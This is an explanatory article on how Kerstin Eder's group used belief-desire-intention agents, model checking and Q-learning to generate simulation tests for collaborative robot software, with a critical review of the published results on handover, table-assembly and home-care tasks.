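# Kerstin Eder's belief-desire-intention agents for generating tests of robotic software

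## Why software for robots that work with people is hard to test

Kerstin Eder, a professor of computer science at the University of Bristol, works on verification, which means checking that a system meets its requirements. In the mid-2010s she, Dejanira Araiza-Illan and Tony Pipe developed a method for testing the software of robots that work side by side with people. The software runs in a simulation, and small reasoning programs called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents determine how the simulated person and surroundings behave. The agents' actions form the test.

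Before working on robots, Eder verified complex chip designs at leading semiconductor companies and at makers of chip-design software, according to her biography on the University of York's *Speakers* page. Chip engineers run a design in simulation before it is manufactured, and much of the difficulty is in choosing tests that exercise its rarely used parts. *Coverage Directed Test Generation Automated by Machine Learning* (Ioannides and Eder, 2012) reviews ways to automate part of that choice with learning algorithms, using a record of what earlier tests exercised to guide the selection of later ones.

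She then took this experience into the "Trustworthy Robotic Assistants" project, which included the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire as partners. RoboticsTomorrow's *BRL Collaborates in Project to Develop Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* (2013) reported that Eder was the project's principal investigator at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Until then, safety work had mostly restricted how robots move near people. The University of Liverpool stated on the project's website that no one had yet tackled the higher-level behaviour of robotic assistants, meaning the decisions behind their movements.

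In *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a talk from November 2019, Eder explained how she thinks people can come to trust such systems. Simple designs help because people can understand them, and transparency helps because a system is easier to follow when it gives some insight into how it decides. The third way is verification and validation, where rigorous proof and simulation-based testing complement each other. She advised robot builders to combine techniques, because no single one covers a whole design in practice, and to learn from fields where verification is more mature, as she had from chip design.

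### The handover task

Much of the project's testing used one small task, in which BERT2, a humanoid torso with two arms, hands an object to a person. The person starts the exchange with a voice command. BERT2 picks up the object, holds it out and signals that the person may take it. The person then gives a second voice command to show they are ready, and the robot takes three readings: whether the person's head points towards the object ("gaze"), whether the person is pulling on it ("pressure"), and whether the person's hand is close to it ("location"). On the real robot, gaze and location come from a motion-tracking system, and pressure comes from small shifts in the robot's finger positions (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*).

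Each reading counts as 1 if it indicates that the person is ready. Anything else, including no reading, counts as not ready. The three readings have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The robot should let go of the object for (1, 1, 1) and keep hold of it for the other seven. It must also decide within a time limit, and the person may lose interest and walk off before it does.

The usual approach to software testing, which concentrates on feeding a program correct and varied data, fails even on this simple task. A gaze reading of 1 is correct data at any moment, but it exercises the release code only if the first command, the robot's reach, the robot's signal and the second command have all come before it, and if pressure and location turn positive inside the same time window. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) therefore argued in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic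 Software in Human-Robot Interactions* that realistic tests must get timing, order and causality right as well as values. A useful test also has to supply the person's side of the interaction, with voice, head, hand and grip as separate streams that run in parallel and respond to what the robot does.

### Proof against simulation

An alternative to testing is to try to prove the software correct. The project's main proof technique was model checking. An engineer writes a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and expresses a requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then searches every possible run of the model. If the requirement fails, the checker returns the sequence of states that led to the failure.

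The result holds for the model, which leaves a lot out. Webster and colleagues needed about 300 lines and nine modules to describe the handover. In that model the person never gets distracted and always looks, pulls and reaches correctly. Each sensor is right 95% of the time, a figure the team chose as a first estimate because it had no measurements. An engineer can add detail, but every new variable multiplies the number of states, and the search soon becomes too large for the computer. Some requirements cannot be expressed in such a model at all. In *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues could not express the rule against closing the gripper near a person's hand, because their model contained no physical space.

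Tools that check program code directly do not need hand-made models, but they exist only for certain languages, such as C and a subset of Ada, and BERT2's control code was in Python. They also mainly detect runtime errors, such as reading past the end of an array, and code without these errors can still cause a robot to drop a table leg on someone's foot.

Simulation runs the real control code against simulated physics, sensors and people, so the tests keep detail that a formal model loses. But each simulation follows only one of an enormous number of possible courses of events, and a thousand clean runs don't guarantee that the next will be clean. The choice of which cases to simulate therefore matters a great deal. Experiments with the physical robot are more realistic, but they are also slower, more expensive and sometimes unsafe, so a team can run only a few. Webster and colleagues describe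 a general trade-off between how realistic a technique is and how much of the system it can cover.

### A testbench from chip design

Chip engineers have worked under the same limit for decades. A chip consists of many blocks that are all active at once, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues saw a parallel in robot software, where many programs run concurrently and exchange messages. They borrowed a method from the chip industry, coverage-driven verification, and built its testbench for BERT2. A testbench is the software around the code under test, here the robot's control program. This one has four parts:

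- The test generator produces the tests.
- The driver turns each test into signals and movements in the simulation while the robot's code runs.
- The checker watches the robot's responses. It consists of assertion monitors, small programs that each watch for one requirement. The gripper monitor, for example, wakes whenever the code closes the robot's hand, and reports a failure if the person's hand is within 5 cm.
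- The coverage collector records how much the tests have exercised.

The group measured coverage in three ways, including code coverage and requirements coverage. Code coverage is the share of program statements that a test executes. Requirements coverage records which assertion monitors a test triggers. This matters because a monitor that is never triggered never reports a failure, so someone who counts only failures can't tell an untested requirement from a satisfied one.

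Cross-product coverage counts combinations of human and robot behaviour. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) lists eleven things the person might do in a handover: never start the robot, start it but never give the second command, present any of the eight sensor combinations, or disengage. The robot can time out, release or not release, which makes 33 pairs. If the code is correct, 13 of these should never occur, such as a release to a person who has disengaged, so the tests target the other 20.

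Engineers use gaps in coverage to decide what to work on next. They usually add more tests, though a gap may also come from a bug in the robot's code or a fault in the testbench.

### Three ways to generate a test

The group split test generation into two stages. The first produces an abstract test, an ordered list of actions without exact values: send the start command, wait, receive the robot's signal, send the second command, look at the object. The second stage makes the test concrete by filling in the values. For example, the start command might last five seconds, and the person's head might turn to a random angle between 15 and 40 degrees. This separates the harder problem of choosing and ordering the actions from the easier one of choosing exact numbers. The three methods the group compared differ in how they produce the abstract test.

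Pseudorandom generation picks a sequence of actions at random, but in a way the computer can reproduce later so that an engineer can rerun a failing test. Without constraints, the simulated person may ignore the handover protocol entirely.

Constrained generation adds rules to the random choice. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) describes it as one of the most widely adopted methods in the chip industry, but random tests tend to exercise the same logic repeatedly, and engineers typically write the constraints by hand. For the handover, the constraint made the simulated person activate the robot properly.

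Model-based generation derives tests from a model of the robot and its surroundings. Here the group put model checking to a second use. They built the model from timed automata, state machines with clocks, and gave the model checker a formula to satisfy. For the release requirement it was, in essence,

E<> (gazeOk ∧ pressureOk ∧ locationOk ∧ released)

which reads: some run of the model eventually reaches a state where all three readings are positive and the robot has released the object. The checker searches for such a run and returns it as a trace. The engineer deletes the robot's own steps from the trace, because the real code will supply those, and the steps that remain are the abstract test. A model checker is good at finding rare sequences, so this method can aim at a chosen situation where random choice has to stumble on it.

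### The 2015 handover study

The second 2015 paper compared these methods on code with 212 Python statements. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 100 unconstrained tests, 100 constrained tests and four model-based tests, one for each of the first four requirements on their list. The table shows some of their results.

| Requirement | Unconstrained (100 tests) | Constrained (100 tests) | Model-based (4 tests) |
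|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all three readings are positive | no checks | no checks | 2 checks, 0 failures |
| Keep the object if any reading is not positive | 30 checks, 0 failures | 94 checks, 0 failures | 2 checks, 0 failures |
| Do not close the gripper too near the person's hand | 46 checks, 2 failures | 100 checks, 0 failures | 4 checks, 0 failures |
| Keep the robot's hand below 250 mm/s | 100 checks, 100 failures | 100 checks, 100 failures | 4 checks, 4 failures |
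| Stay below 250 mm/s in a collision with the person | no checks | no checks | 1 check, 1 failure |

None of the 200 random tests checked whether the robot lets go when it should, which is the purpose of the task. If the three readings had been coin tosses, about a dozen of the 94 constrained tests that reached a decision would have had all three positive (1, 1, 1). The cross-product results suggest why none did. In a separate batch of 100 unconstrained tests, 55 never started the robot and 11 started it but never gave the second command. Of the 34 that reached the sensors, 26 had no positive reading and eight had exactly one. A missing reading counts as negative, so a random sequence produces three positive readings only if it includes looking, pulling and reaching, each done correctly and in time, which seldom happens.

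By contrast, only the unconstrained tests found the gripper failures. The four model-based tests found none, but this is weak evidence, because at a rate of two failures in 46 checks, four tests in a row would pass about five times in six. The constrained tests are more informative, because 100 checks without a failure would be surprising at that rate. They probably missed the fault because of the constraint itself. In the earlier 2015 paper's example, the simulated person must wait for the robot's signal before doing anything else, and by then the gripper has already closed. This rule made the tests more sensible, but it would also have removed the behaviour that exposed the fault.

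One of the four model-based tests led to a collision between the robot and a person above the speed limit, although none of the four targeted collisions. Every test exposed the general speed violations, so finding them did not require sophisticated testing. To fix them, the team suggested putting explicit speed limits into the robot's motion.

The methods also complemented each other on cross-product coverage. The unconstrained batch reached seven of the 20 target pairs. Model-based generation, with 340 concrete tests, reached 18, missing the two in which the person never gets the exchange started. The methods reached all 20 only when combined. The study covered one short program and one task, and the model-based tests had an advantage because an engineer had picked their targets. Still, the results make a good case for using random and model-based tests together, with the effort of building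 the models as the main remaining obstacle.

The group wanted to reduce the work of generating tests with a model checker. An automaton has to be small enough for the model checker to search, so the engineer must strip out detail. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) notes that this is time-consuming and often done by hand several times. Each test target then needs its own logical formula, which takes a good understanding of formal logic to write. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) adds that the manual work is often error-prone. The group considered other modelling languages, including process algebras and the diagrams of the Unified Modeling Language, but thought them unsuited to environments with people in them. They turned to belief-desire-intention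 (BDI) agents because they wanted models that an engineer could write more intuitively, that stayed closer to the behaviour of the actual code, and in which the person had goals and made choices.

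## How the agents produce a test

### From a theory of intention to a programming language

The BDI architecture began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In 1987 he proposed that people act on intentions as well as on beliefs and desires, and that an intention is a commitment to do something. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. Once that person has settled on pasta for Saturday, they have to decide things like when to buy the ingredients, but they no longer need to consider options such as visiting a music shop. Intentions have to be stable enough for the person to finish the shopping and flexible enough to change if the shop runs out of pasta.

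In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this into a design for artificial agents. Like a person, an agent has limited time to reason, and in their design its existing plans reduce how much reasoning it must do.

The programming languages that followed kept the vocabulary but simplified the reasoning. As de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan explain in the survey *BDI Agent Architectures* (2020), a BDI program starts with beliefs, often goals, and a library of plans. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, other agents and itself. Goals take the place of desires. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, along with the plans it is following to reach that goal.

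Each plan in the library has a trigger, a context, and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, such as a new goal or a new belief. The context states what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable. The body lists the steps, which can be actions, changes to the agent's beliefs, or further goals. An interpreter runs the agent in a loop. In each cycle, it collects new events, updates the beliefs, matches each event with a plan whose context holds, and carries out one step of one intention.

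Eder's group wrote their agents in AgentSpeak, a language with syntax similar to that of the logic language Prolog, and ran them in Jason, an interpreter written in Java. Goals in Jason are tasks to do, such as grabbing a table leg, rather than states of the world to bring about. A programmer writes all the plans beforehand, and the agent selects which ones to run and in what order. A simulated person built this way can therefore take only the individual steps its programmer foresaw, though those steps may combine in unforeseen ways.

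### From the thing tested to the tester

Before 2016, researchers who combined BDI agents with testing mostly tested the agents themselves. They checked whether an agent held the right beliefs, chose the right plan or sent a message at the right time. Araiza-Illan and colleagues instead placed the agents in the test environment, and they knew of no earlier work that had used BDI agents as models for generating tests.

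Eder and her colleagues thought the BDI architecture suited human-robot interaction because a person in a handover has a purpose, acts on what they notice and may change their mind. Similarly, BDI agents have goals, choose between plans based on their beliefs, and can drop an intention in response to an event. Every plan in a run also has a trigger and a context, so an engineer can trace why the simulated person spoke or looked away.

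The team also chose agents because they found setting beliefs more intuitive than writing a formula for a model checker. This is plausible, although it is the judgement of the people who designed the method. To produce a complete handover, the team set four beliefs: the person would ask for a leg, wait until the robot was ready, position head and hand, and then announce that they were ready.

### One test, step by step

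The task for these agents was a longer version of the handover. BERT2 and a person assemble a table, and the person asks for its four legs one at a time. Each leg goes through the same handover sequence as before. If the robot decides not to release a leg, it should discard the leg for resupply. The table is complete after four successful handovers within a time limit. The code under test has 264 Python statements. The simulated sensors make errors, as real ones do. For example, a leg may wobble in the robot's hand and distort the pressure reading, or something may block the view of the person's head or hand.

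The model has four agents, which represent the person, the sensors, the robot's code and the verification agent. The verification agent, or "meta" agent, has no part in the assembly. It steers the others by sending them beliefs. Araiza-Illan and colleagues illustrate the start of a run with these three plans:

| Agent | Plan in AgentSpeak | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verification agent | `+!control : true <- .send(human,tell,leg2).` | In any circumstances, send the human agent the belief "leg2". |
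| Human agent | `+!activate : leg2 <- .send(robot_code,tell,leg).` | Given the belief "leg2", send the robot-code agent the belief "leg". |
| Robot-code agent | `+!waiting : leg <- !grabLeg.` | While waiting, given the belief "leg", take on the goal of grabbing a leg. |

In each plan, the trigger is before the colon, the context is between the colon and the arrow, and the body is after the arrow. The symbols "+!" mean the agent has acquired a goal. The human agent begins with the goal "activate", but its plan for that goal can't run until "leg2" arrives. The robot-code agent begins by waiting, and a second plan sends it back to waiting as long as it lacks the belief "leg". Once "leg2" arrives, the human agent makes its request and the robot-code agent reaches for a leg.

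The rest of the run works the same way. Each of the robot-code agent's plans ends by setting the goal that allows the next plan, in the order the real code follows. In a fuller version, Araiza-Illan and colleagues also made the agent delete the belief "leg" when it acts on that belief, so that one request can't cause two grabs.

Jason runs the agents to completion in less than five seconds, and the sequence of plans they execute forms a trace. As with a model checker's trace, removing the robot's steps leaves the abstract test. The robot-code agent is there to give the human agent something to respond to while the test is being generated.

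### From the abstract test to the real code

The next stage fills in the values. Araiza-Illan and colleagues give this fragment as an example:

| Abstract test | Concrete test |
|---|---|
| Send "leg" | Speak the first voice command for 5 seconds |
| Receive the robot's signal | Wait for at most 60 seconds |
| Send "humanReady" | Speak the second voice command for 2 seconds |
| Set gaze to 1 | Move the head to an offset of 0.1 to 0.2, a distance of 0.5 to 0.6 and an angle of 15 to 40 degrees |

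The generator can draw from these ranges repeatedly to turn one abstract test into several concrete ones. In the first experiments, the team made five concrete tests from each of two abstract tests. In these abstract tests, the person asked for legs but then lost interest or never gave the second command.

The driver passes these actions to the simulation, which runs in Gazebo, a physics simulator. The person is represented by a floating head and hand, which a separate program moves. A model of the gaze sensor uses the head's position to calculate whether the person is looking at the leg, and the robot's code reads the sensor. "Gaze = 1" in the abstract test is therefore an instruction for the simulated person to look at the leg, not a value passed directly to the code under test.

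A more conventional software test would write the value straight into the program's input. This is simpler, but it easily creates impossible situations, such as a pull on a leg when nobody's hand is near it. Going through the simulated person kept the inputs consistent with each other and with the physics, but gave the team less control. Because the sensors make errors, the robot may still discard a leg when the person does everything right, so a test aimed at four successful handovers will not always produce them.

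The generator completes the list before the simulation starts. The simulated person can wait for the robot's signal but can't depart from the list if the robot does something unexpected.

### Choosing the belief sets

Since the verification agent's beliefs determine the test, generating a varied set of tests comes down to choosing varied belief sets. The table-assembly model offers 38 beliefs:

- four for requesting one to four legs
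- two for whether the person gets bored
- 32 for the sensor readings, with eight combinations for each of the four legs.

Each belief can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2³⁸ possible sets, or about 275 billion. At five seconds a run, the agents would need more than 40,000 years to try them all.

Most of these sets are useless because they contradict themselves or omit something the protocol requires. If a sensible set contains one number of legs, one answer on boredom and one sensor combination for each leg requested, only 2 × (8 + 8² + 8³ + 8⁴) = 9,360 sets remain. The agents could run them all in 13 hours, but turning them into simulations, at up to 300 seconds each, could take about a month, so some selection is still necessary.

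Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared three ways to select belief sets. For the first, they wrote 130 sets by hand, using their knowledge of the task to cover every number of legs, bored and attentive people, and good and bad sensor readings. For the second, a program picked 100 sets at random. This also took some human guidance, because the team first sorted the 38 beliefs into six groups aimed at the same situations. The third was Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn higher rewards.

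### How Q-learning picks beliefs

Here an action means adding one belief to the set. The program keeps a table of values, written Q(p, b), which estimate how useful it is to add belief b when the agents have just triggered plan p. After each run of the agents it measures how many of their plans the run has covered, converts that into a reward r, and updates the table:

Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max Q(p′, b′)]

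The new value blends the old value with the latest evidence, and the learning rate α sets how much the evidence counts. The last term is the best value available from the next plan, p′, and the discount γ sets how much that future value counts. The team used γ = 0.1, so a reward of 100 that arrives one belief later counts as 10, and two beliefs later as 1. This is a severe discount for a problem in which beliefs are useful mainly in combination.

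The formula refers to plans. The human agent has 48 plans and the robot-code agent has 12, but the team describes the table as 38 by 38. In practice, the program probably used the previously chosen belief to represent the agents' state.

The program chooses the next belief at random, with probabilities that favour high values:

P(b) = e^(Q(p, b)/kT) / Σ e^(Q(p, b′)/kT)

The sum runs over all 38 beliefs. The constant kT, or "temperature", which the team set to 10, controls how strongly the program favours the better ones. A higher temperature would spread the choices more evenly.

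The rewards depended on the coverage of the two agents. Maximum coverage earned +100. Nearly maximum coverage earned +5 for the human agent and +1 for the robot-code agent, and poor coverage earned −100.

Suppose all the values start at zero, so each belief has a probability of 1/38, or 2.6%. The program adds a belief, and the run receives a reward of 100. At a learning rate of 0.1, the belief's new value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (100 + 0) = 10. In the second formula, this belief now contributes e¹ ≈ 2.72 to the sum, while the other 37 contribute 1 each. Its probability rises to 2.72/39.72, or about 6.8%. A reward of −100 would have cut it to about 1%. A reward of +5 would have raised it only to 2.8%, so the program mostly learns to distinguish full coverage from poor coverage.

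After the learning finished, the team generated 134 abstract tests from the best and second-best belief sets in the Q-learning table. They didn't have to write the sets by hand, but they still designed the rewards and required each set to begin with a request for one to four legs.

### Whether the learning converged

Araiza-Illan and colleagues reported that the values converged after about 300 iterations, or three hours, and they ran another 700 to demonstrate it. By convergence they meant that the largest change in the table from one iteration to the next had fallen almost to zero. Their algorithm uses a threshold of 0.0001, but the published version reverses the inequality, so it would keep learning only while the changes were smaller than that.

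A small change in the table is weak evidence that it has settled, because the team also shrank the learning rate, α = 0.1 × 0.9ʲ, where j is the iteration number. Each update changes an entry by α times the gap between the new evidence and the old value. With rewards between −100 and 100 and a discount of 0.1, values that start at zero stay within about ±111, so the gap can't exceed about 222. The largest possible change at iteration j is then about 22 × 0.9ʲ, which drops below 0.0001 at iteration 117. After about 120 iterations, the table would look settled whatever the rewards had been.

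The team saw the changes become negligible at around 300 iterations, which suggests that their program lowered the learning rate more slowly than the printed formula, or that j counted something other than iterations. The objection holds either way. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the method finds the true values if the program keeps trying every action in every state forever, and if the learning rates for each state-action pair have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite one. The infinite sum ensures that the program can always correct an early mistake. Rates of 0.1 × 0.9ʲ add up to only 1, however long the program runs. If j counts iterations, 95% of that total is used up in the first 29, about 17 minutes into the three hours. Ignoring the discounted term, an entry that earned 100 every time would level off at about 64.

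The flat curve doesn't show that the program had found the best belief sets. No finite run can fully meet the theorem's conditions, though Q-learning often works well without them. Running the agents on all 9,360 sensible sets would have been a better check, because it would have shown which sets covered the most plans. It would have taken at most 13 hours, compared with the nine hours the team spent on 1,000 iterations. For testing, the learned sets don't have to be the best, as long as they produce tests that exercise the real code well. The team measured that separately in simulation.

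### The cost of the models

All three ways of selecting beliefs require someone to write the agents first. Araiza-Illan and colleagues report that their model for the table task has 79 plans and 348 lines and took about six hours to build. That is a modest effort, but the model covers one task and a short program, and an engineer has to revise it whenever the protocol between person and robot changes.

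The robot-code agent is the unusual part of this work because it duplicates, in outline, the program that the team wants to test. It needed only 12 plans to summarise the program's 264 statements, because the programmers had already organised the code as a state machine, with separate states for waiting, moving, sensing and deciding. Code without that structure would take more work to summarise. Araiza-Illan and colleagues suggest that developers could also build the agents first and generate the robot's code from them.

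The team checked the agents by stepping through their runs during development, which can miss errors. A mistake in the robot-code agent would not make faulty code pass, because the assertion monitors check the real code in the simulation. But it could make the simulated person wait for a signal that never comes, or leave part of the code untested. The same applies to anything the engineer left out when reducing 264 statements to 12 plans. The rewards in Q-learning are based on coverage of the agents' plans, so they do not steer the search towards behaviour that exists only in the code.

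## Experiments with two simulated robots

Eder's group published three experiments with the agents in 2016. The March and July experiments used the table-assembly task. The September experiment added a home-care robot and compared the agents with timed automata, the models the group had used in 2015.

### A first trial with hand-picked beliefs

In March, Araiza-Illan and colleagues chose belief sets by hand and turned the resulting 130 abstract tests into 138 concrete ones. They also ran 30 constrained pseudorandom tests. They built all 30 so that the person never asks for a leg and the robot only waits until it times out, so the results are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

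The team wanted to see 13 combinations of human and robot behaviour. The agents produced 12 of them, and the random tests produced the last one, in which nobody requests a leg. The table shows how many agent tests reached each of the other 12.

| Legs requested | All readings positive for every leg | A reading not positive for at least one leg | Person got bored, robot timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
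| 4 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 14 |
| 1 | 11 | 22 | 5 |

Only one test in 138 produced a complete table, which takes four successful handovers. Those handovers require 12 positive sensor readings, so a single sensor error is enough to prevent this.

In 91 tests the robot reached a point where it should release a leg, and in one of these it took too long. In 12 tests it closed its gripper while the person's hand was too near. The team suggested tracking the person's hand and stopping the gripper when the two come close.

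After the team added limits to the motion planning, the robot kept to its speed limit in every test. But the requirement had changed since 2015, from 250 mm/s for the robot's hand to 0.25 radians per second for its joints. One joint turning at that rate moves a hand that is one metre from it at 250 mm/s, and several joints turning together can move the hand faster, so the new result doesn't show that the robot meets the old limit.

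The team compared the code coverage of selected agent tests with results from its 2015 work on the handover. Model-based tests reached high coverage much sooner than random ones, though the older tests had run on an earlier program.

### Choosing beliefs by hand, at random or by learning

In July, Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared the three ways of choosing belief sets. As a baseline, they added 100 pseudorandom tests built by drawing freely from the simulated person's ten commands. The table shows how many tests each monitor ran in and how many tests failed.

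| Requirement | Agents, sets chosen by hand (138 tests) | Agents, random sets (100) | Agents, Q-learning (134) | Pseudorandom, no agents (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the leg if all three readings are positive | 91 checked, 1 failed | 7 checked, 0 failed | 24 checked, 0 failed | 1 checked, 0 failed |
| Keep the leg if any reading is not positive | 100 checked, 0 failed | 73 checked, 0 failed | 94 checked, 0 failed | 18 checked, 0 failed |
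| Do not close the gripper too near the person's hand | 138 checked, 12 failed | 99 checked, 10 failed | 132 checked, 11 failed | 36 checked, 20 failed |

Every test also passed the joint-speed requirement. The results for hand-chosen sets are identical to those from March, so the team probably reused them. The published table's entry for the gripper requirement is inconsistent, because it lists 138 passes and 12 failures out of 138 tests. The other methods' results count each test once, so the correct figures are most likely 126 passes and 12 failures.

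The authors concluded that the learning version "clearly outperforms existing approaches" in coverage, diversity and automation, but it did not outperform them on code or requirement coverage. All three agent methods reached the same maximum code coverage. Every method, including the baseline, triggered every requirement monitor at least once, and 66% of the hand-chosen tests checked the release requirement, compared with 18% of the learned ones.

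Repeated checks matter because some failures are rare. The slow release occurred once in 91 checks. If that is the true rate, the 24 checks in the learned tests had slightly less than a one in four chance of exposing it. The authors wrote that hand-chosen sets have a limited ability to detect violations, but only the hand-chosen tests caught the slow release.

The evidence on test diversity is weak. The team sorted the tests by the share of code each one executed and interpreted each step in the resulting graph as another decision point reached. This measure would not distinguish two tests that executed different lines but the same share of the code. Belief sets chosen at random did worse than those chosen by hand or through learning, which supports learning over random choice but not over choice by hand.

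The claim about automation is better supported, since three hours of learning replaced writing belief sets by hand. The team didn't report how long it took to write the 130 sets, so the time saved is unknown. It could be considerable for a larger task with hundreds of beliefs, where nobody can tell in advance which combinations matter.

### Agents against timed automata

The September experiment is the most informative of the three because it compared the agents with a strong alternative, model checking of automata. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 160 tests per method on table assembly, with slightly modified code. For the automata, they wrote 91 logical formulas and used the model checker to produce a trace for each. For the agents, they specified belief sets that gave 131 abstract tests, and they did not include the learning version.

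The belief sets covered everything the formulas did and more. The team designed some of them to produce rare events, such as four correct handovers. Any advantage for the agents could therefore come partly from a better choice of targets.

The second task used TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a simulated flat. It looks after a person with limited mobility by bringing food, clearing the table, and checking the fridge door and the sink taps. It should wait at its recharging station between jobs and ignore unrecognised commands. A small dog also lives in the flat. The robot's code, 265 lines of Python, reads a laser scanner and stops the robot if anything comes within 20 cm.

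The agent model for this task has a verification agent and four other agents, which represent the robot's code, the person, the dog and the collision sensor. The dog agent can choose whether to collide with the robot. The verification agent can send only five beliefs, one for each of the four jobs and one for an invalid command. The team ran 50 tests per method, each lasting up to 700 seconds.

The agent tests covered 92% of the code in table assembly, and many individual tests covered that much on their own. In home care they finished at 86%, higher than both other methods, although the pseudorandom tests had started well. The agent and automata tests both covered all 14 groups of combinations of human and robot behaviour in table assembly, while the pseudorandom tests missed three, all involving requests for three or four legs. In home care, every method covered all six groups.

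A random sequence rarely gets through the table protocol. But in home care, a single valid command is enough to set the robot going, so random choice does nearly as well as a model.

### Failing tests and underlying faults

The authors also concluded that the agent tests were the most effective at finding violations. These are the results for table assembly, as failing tests out of those that checked the requirement:

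| Requirement | Pseudorandom | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or discard a leg in time once the sensors have been read | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| Release the leg if all three readings are positive | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
| Keep the leg if any reading is not positive | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
| Always release or discard a leg when activated | 0 of 57 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 72 |
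| Do not close the gripper too near the person's hand | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |

All 480 tests satisfied a sixth requirement, on joint speed. The agents exposed violations of four requirements, the automata of three and pseudorandom generation of two. However, the automata triggered the first five monitors more often than the agents did, and produced about three times as many failures on the first requirement and twice as many on the second.

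The agents' lead over the automata is due entirely to the requirement to keep the leg, which failed in two of the agents' 160 tests. If each failure had been equally likely to occur under either method, both would have occurred in the agents' tests one time in four. The automata tests checked this requirement more often, which lowers the chance to about one in six, still too high to rule out luck.

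Another problem with counting violated requirements is that one fault can produce many failures and break several requirements. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robot testing, distinguishes a failure, where a system doesn't do what it should, from a fault, such as the wrong or missing code that causes it.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues attribute the failures of the first three requirements to the robot sometimes not deciding in time whether to release the leg. The gripper failures occur because nothing in the code stops the robot's hand from closing when a person's hand is near. On this account, the tests revealed two problems, and each of the three methods exposed both. The violation that only the agents' tests found was probably another symptom of the late decision.

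The same caution applies to the automata's 50 failures. The team reached 160 concrete tests by filling in some abstract ones several times with different values, so some of the 50 may be near-repeats of the same sequence.

In home care, the automata tests failed most often on every requirement:

| Requirement | Pseudorandom | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring food taken from the fridge to the table | 7 of 23 | 11 of 30 | 6 of 23 |
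| When idle, go to or stay at the recharging station | 7 of 26 | 16 of 29 | 7 of 28 |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s | 11 of 49 | 19 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Do not stand still elsewhere for long | 36 of 49 | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

These failures also have two main causes. When the robot collides with the dog, it falls over and can't get up, so it fails at the current job and any that follow. The speed failures occur because the code doesn't limit the base's speed. All three methods exposed both problems, and the agents did about as well as random choice. Oddly, none of the four requirements forbids hitting the dog, so the monitors detected a collision only when the robot then failed to meet one of those requirements.

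### What an orderly person misses

The gripper requirement is the one in table assembly most directly concerned with injury, and the pseudorandom tests produced far more failures of it than the tests from either model. In September they produced 31 failures, compared with two for the automata and four for the agents. In July they produced 20 failures in 100 tests, while the three agent methods produced failures in 8% to 10% of theirs. The 2015 handover study showed the same pattern.

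The likely reason is that the models describe a person who mostly follows the protocol. This person asks for a leg, waits for the robot's signal and then reaches out, by which time the gripper has closed. A random sequence can put the hand near the gripper at any moment. The agents can make the person get bored, look away or fail to pull, but none of the 38 beliefs is meant to make the person reach in too early. The random tests found more of these failures even though they executed less of the code. This supports a warning from Chur and colleagues that high coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will detect defects.

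In March, Araiza-Illan and colleagues at Bristol described random sequences as a way to depart from rational behaviour and check that the code is robust. An engineer could also write plans for a careless or impatient person, but would first have to think of that behaviour.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), a group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, search for hazardous worker behaviour in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*. They argue that a simulation can miss critical hazards if it includes only the behaviour people expect of a worker. In their example, a worker brings parts to a robot arm while a driverless cart takes the finished ones away. The worker performs six actions, each of four possible kinds, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The program removes impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking it up,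 which leaves 266. It simulates these in order of how far they depart from the intended sequence, then uses its remaining simulations to test variations of the riskiest ones.

With 500 simulations this search found an average of 34 hazardous behaviours, against 27 for a random search. The hazardous behaviours differed from the intended sequence by about three errors on average, where an error means adding, omitting, replacing or swapping an action. The team had planted the safety flaws and made them depend on unusual behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such hazards are. It does suggest simulating a person who can break the protocol but takes only physically possible actions, as a middle way between an obedient person and a random one.

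### The effort of modelling

The agents have a clearer advantage over the automata in the work they require. Araiza-Illan and colleagues reported these figures:

| | Table assembly: automata | Table assembly: agents | Home care: automata | Home care: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build the model | about 10.5 hours | about 6 hours | about 5.5 hours | about 3 hours |
| Lines in the model | 725 | 348 | 722 | 131 |
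| Time to generate one abstract test | 0.001 to 33.4 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.001 to 2.8 seconds | 1 second |

The agents cut modelling time by a little over 40% on both tasks. The authors say the figures are for a roboticist with similar training in the two tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the number of participants is unclear. If the same person built both models of a task, the second would have been easier because they already understood the task. The paper gives no separate time for writing the 91 formulas or choosing the belief sets, though the authors thought the agents saved work there too.

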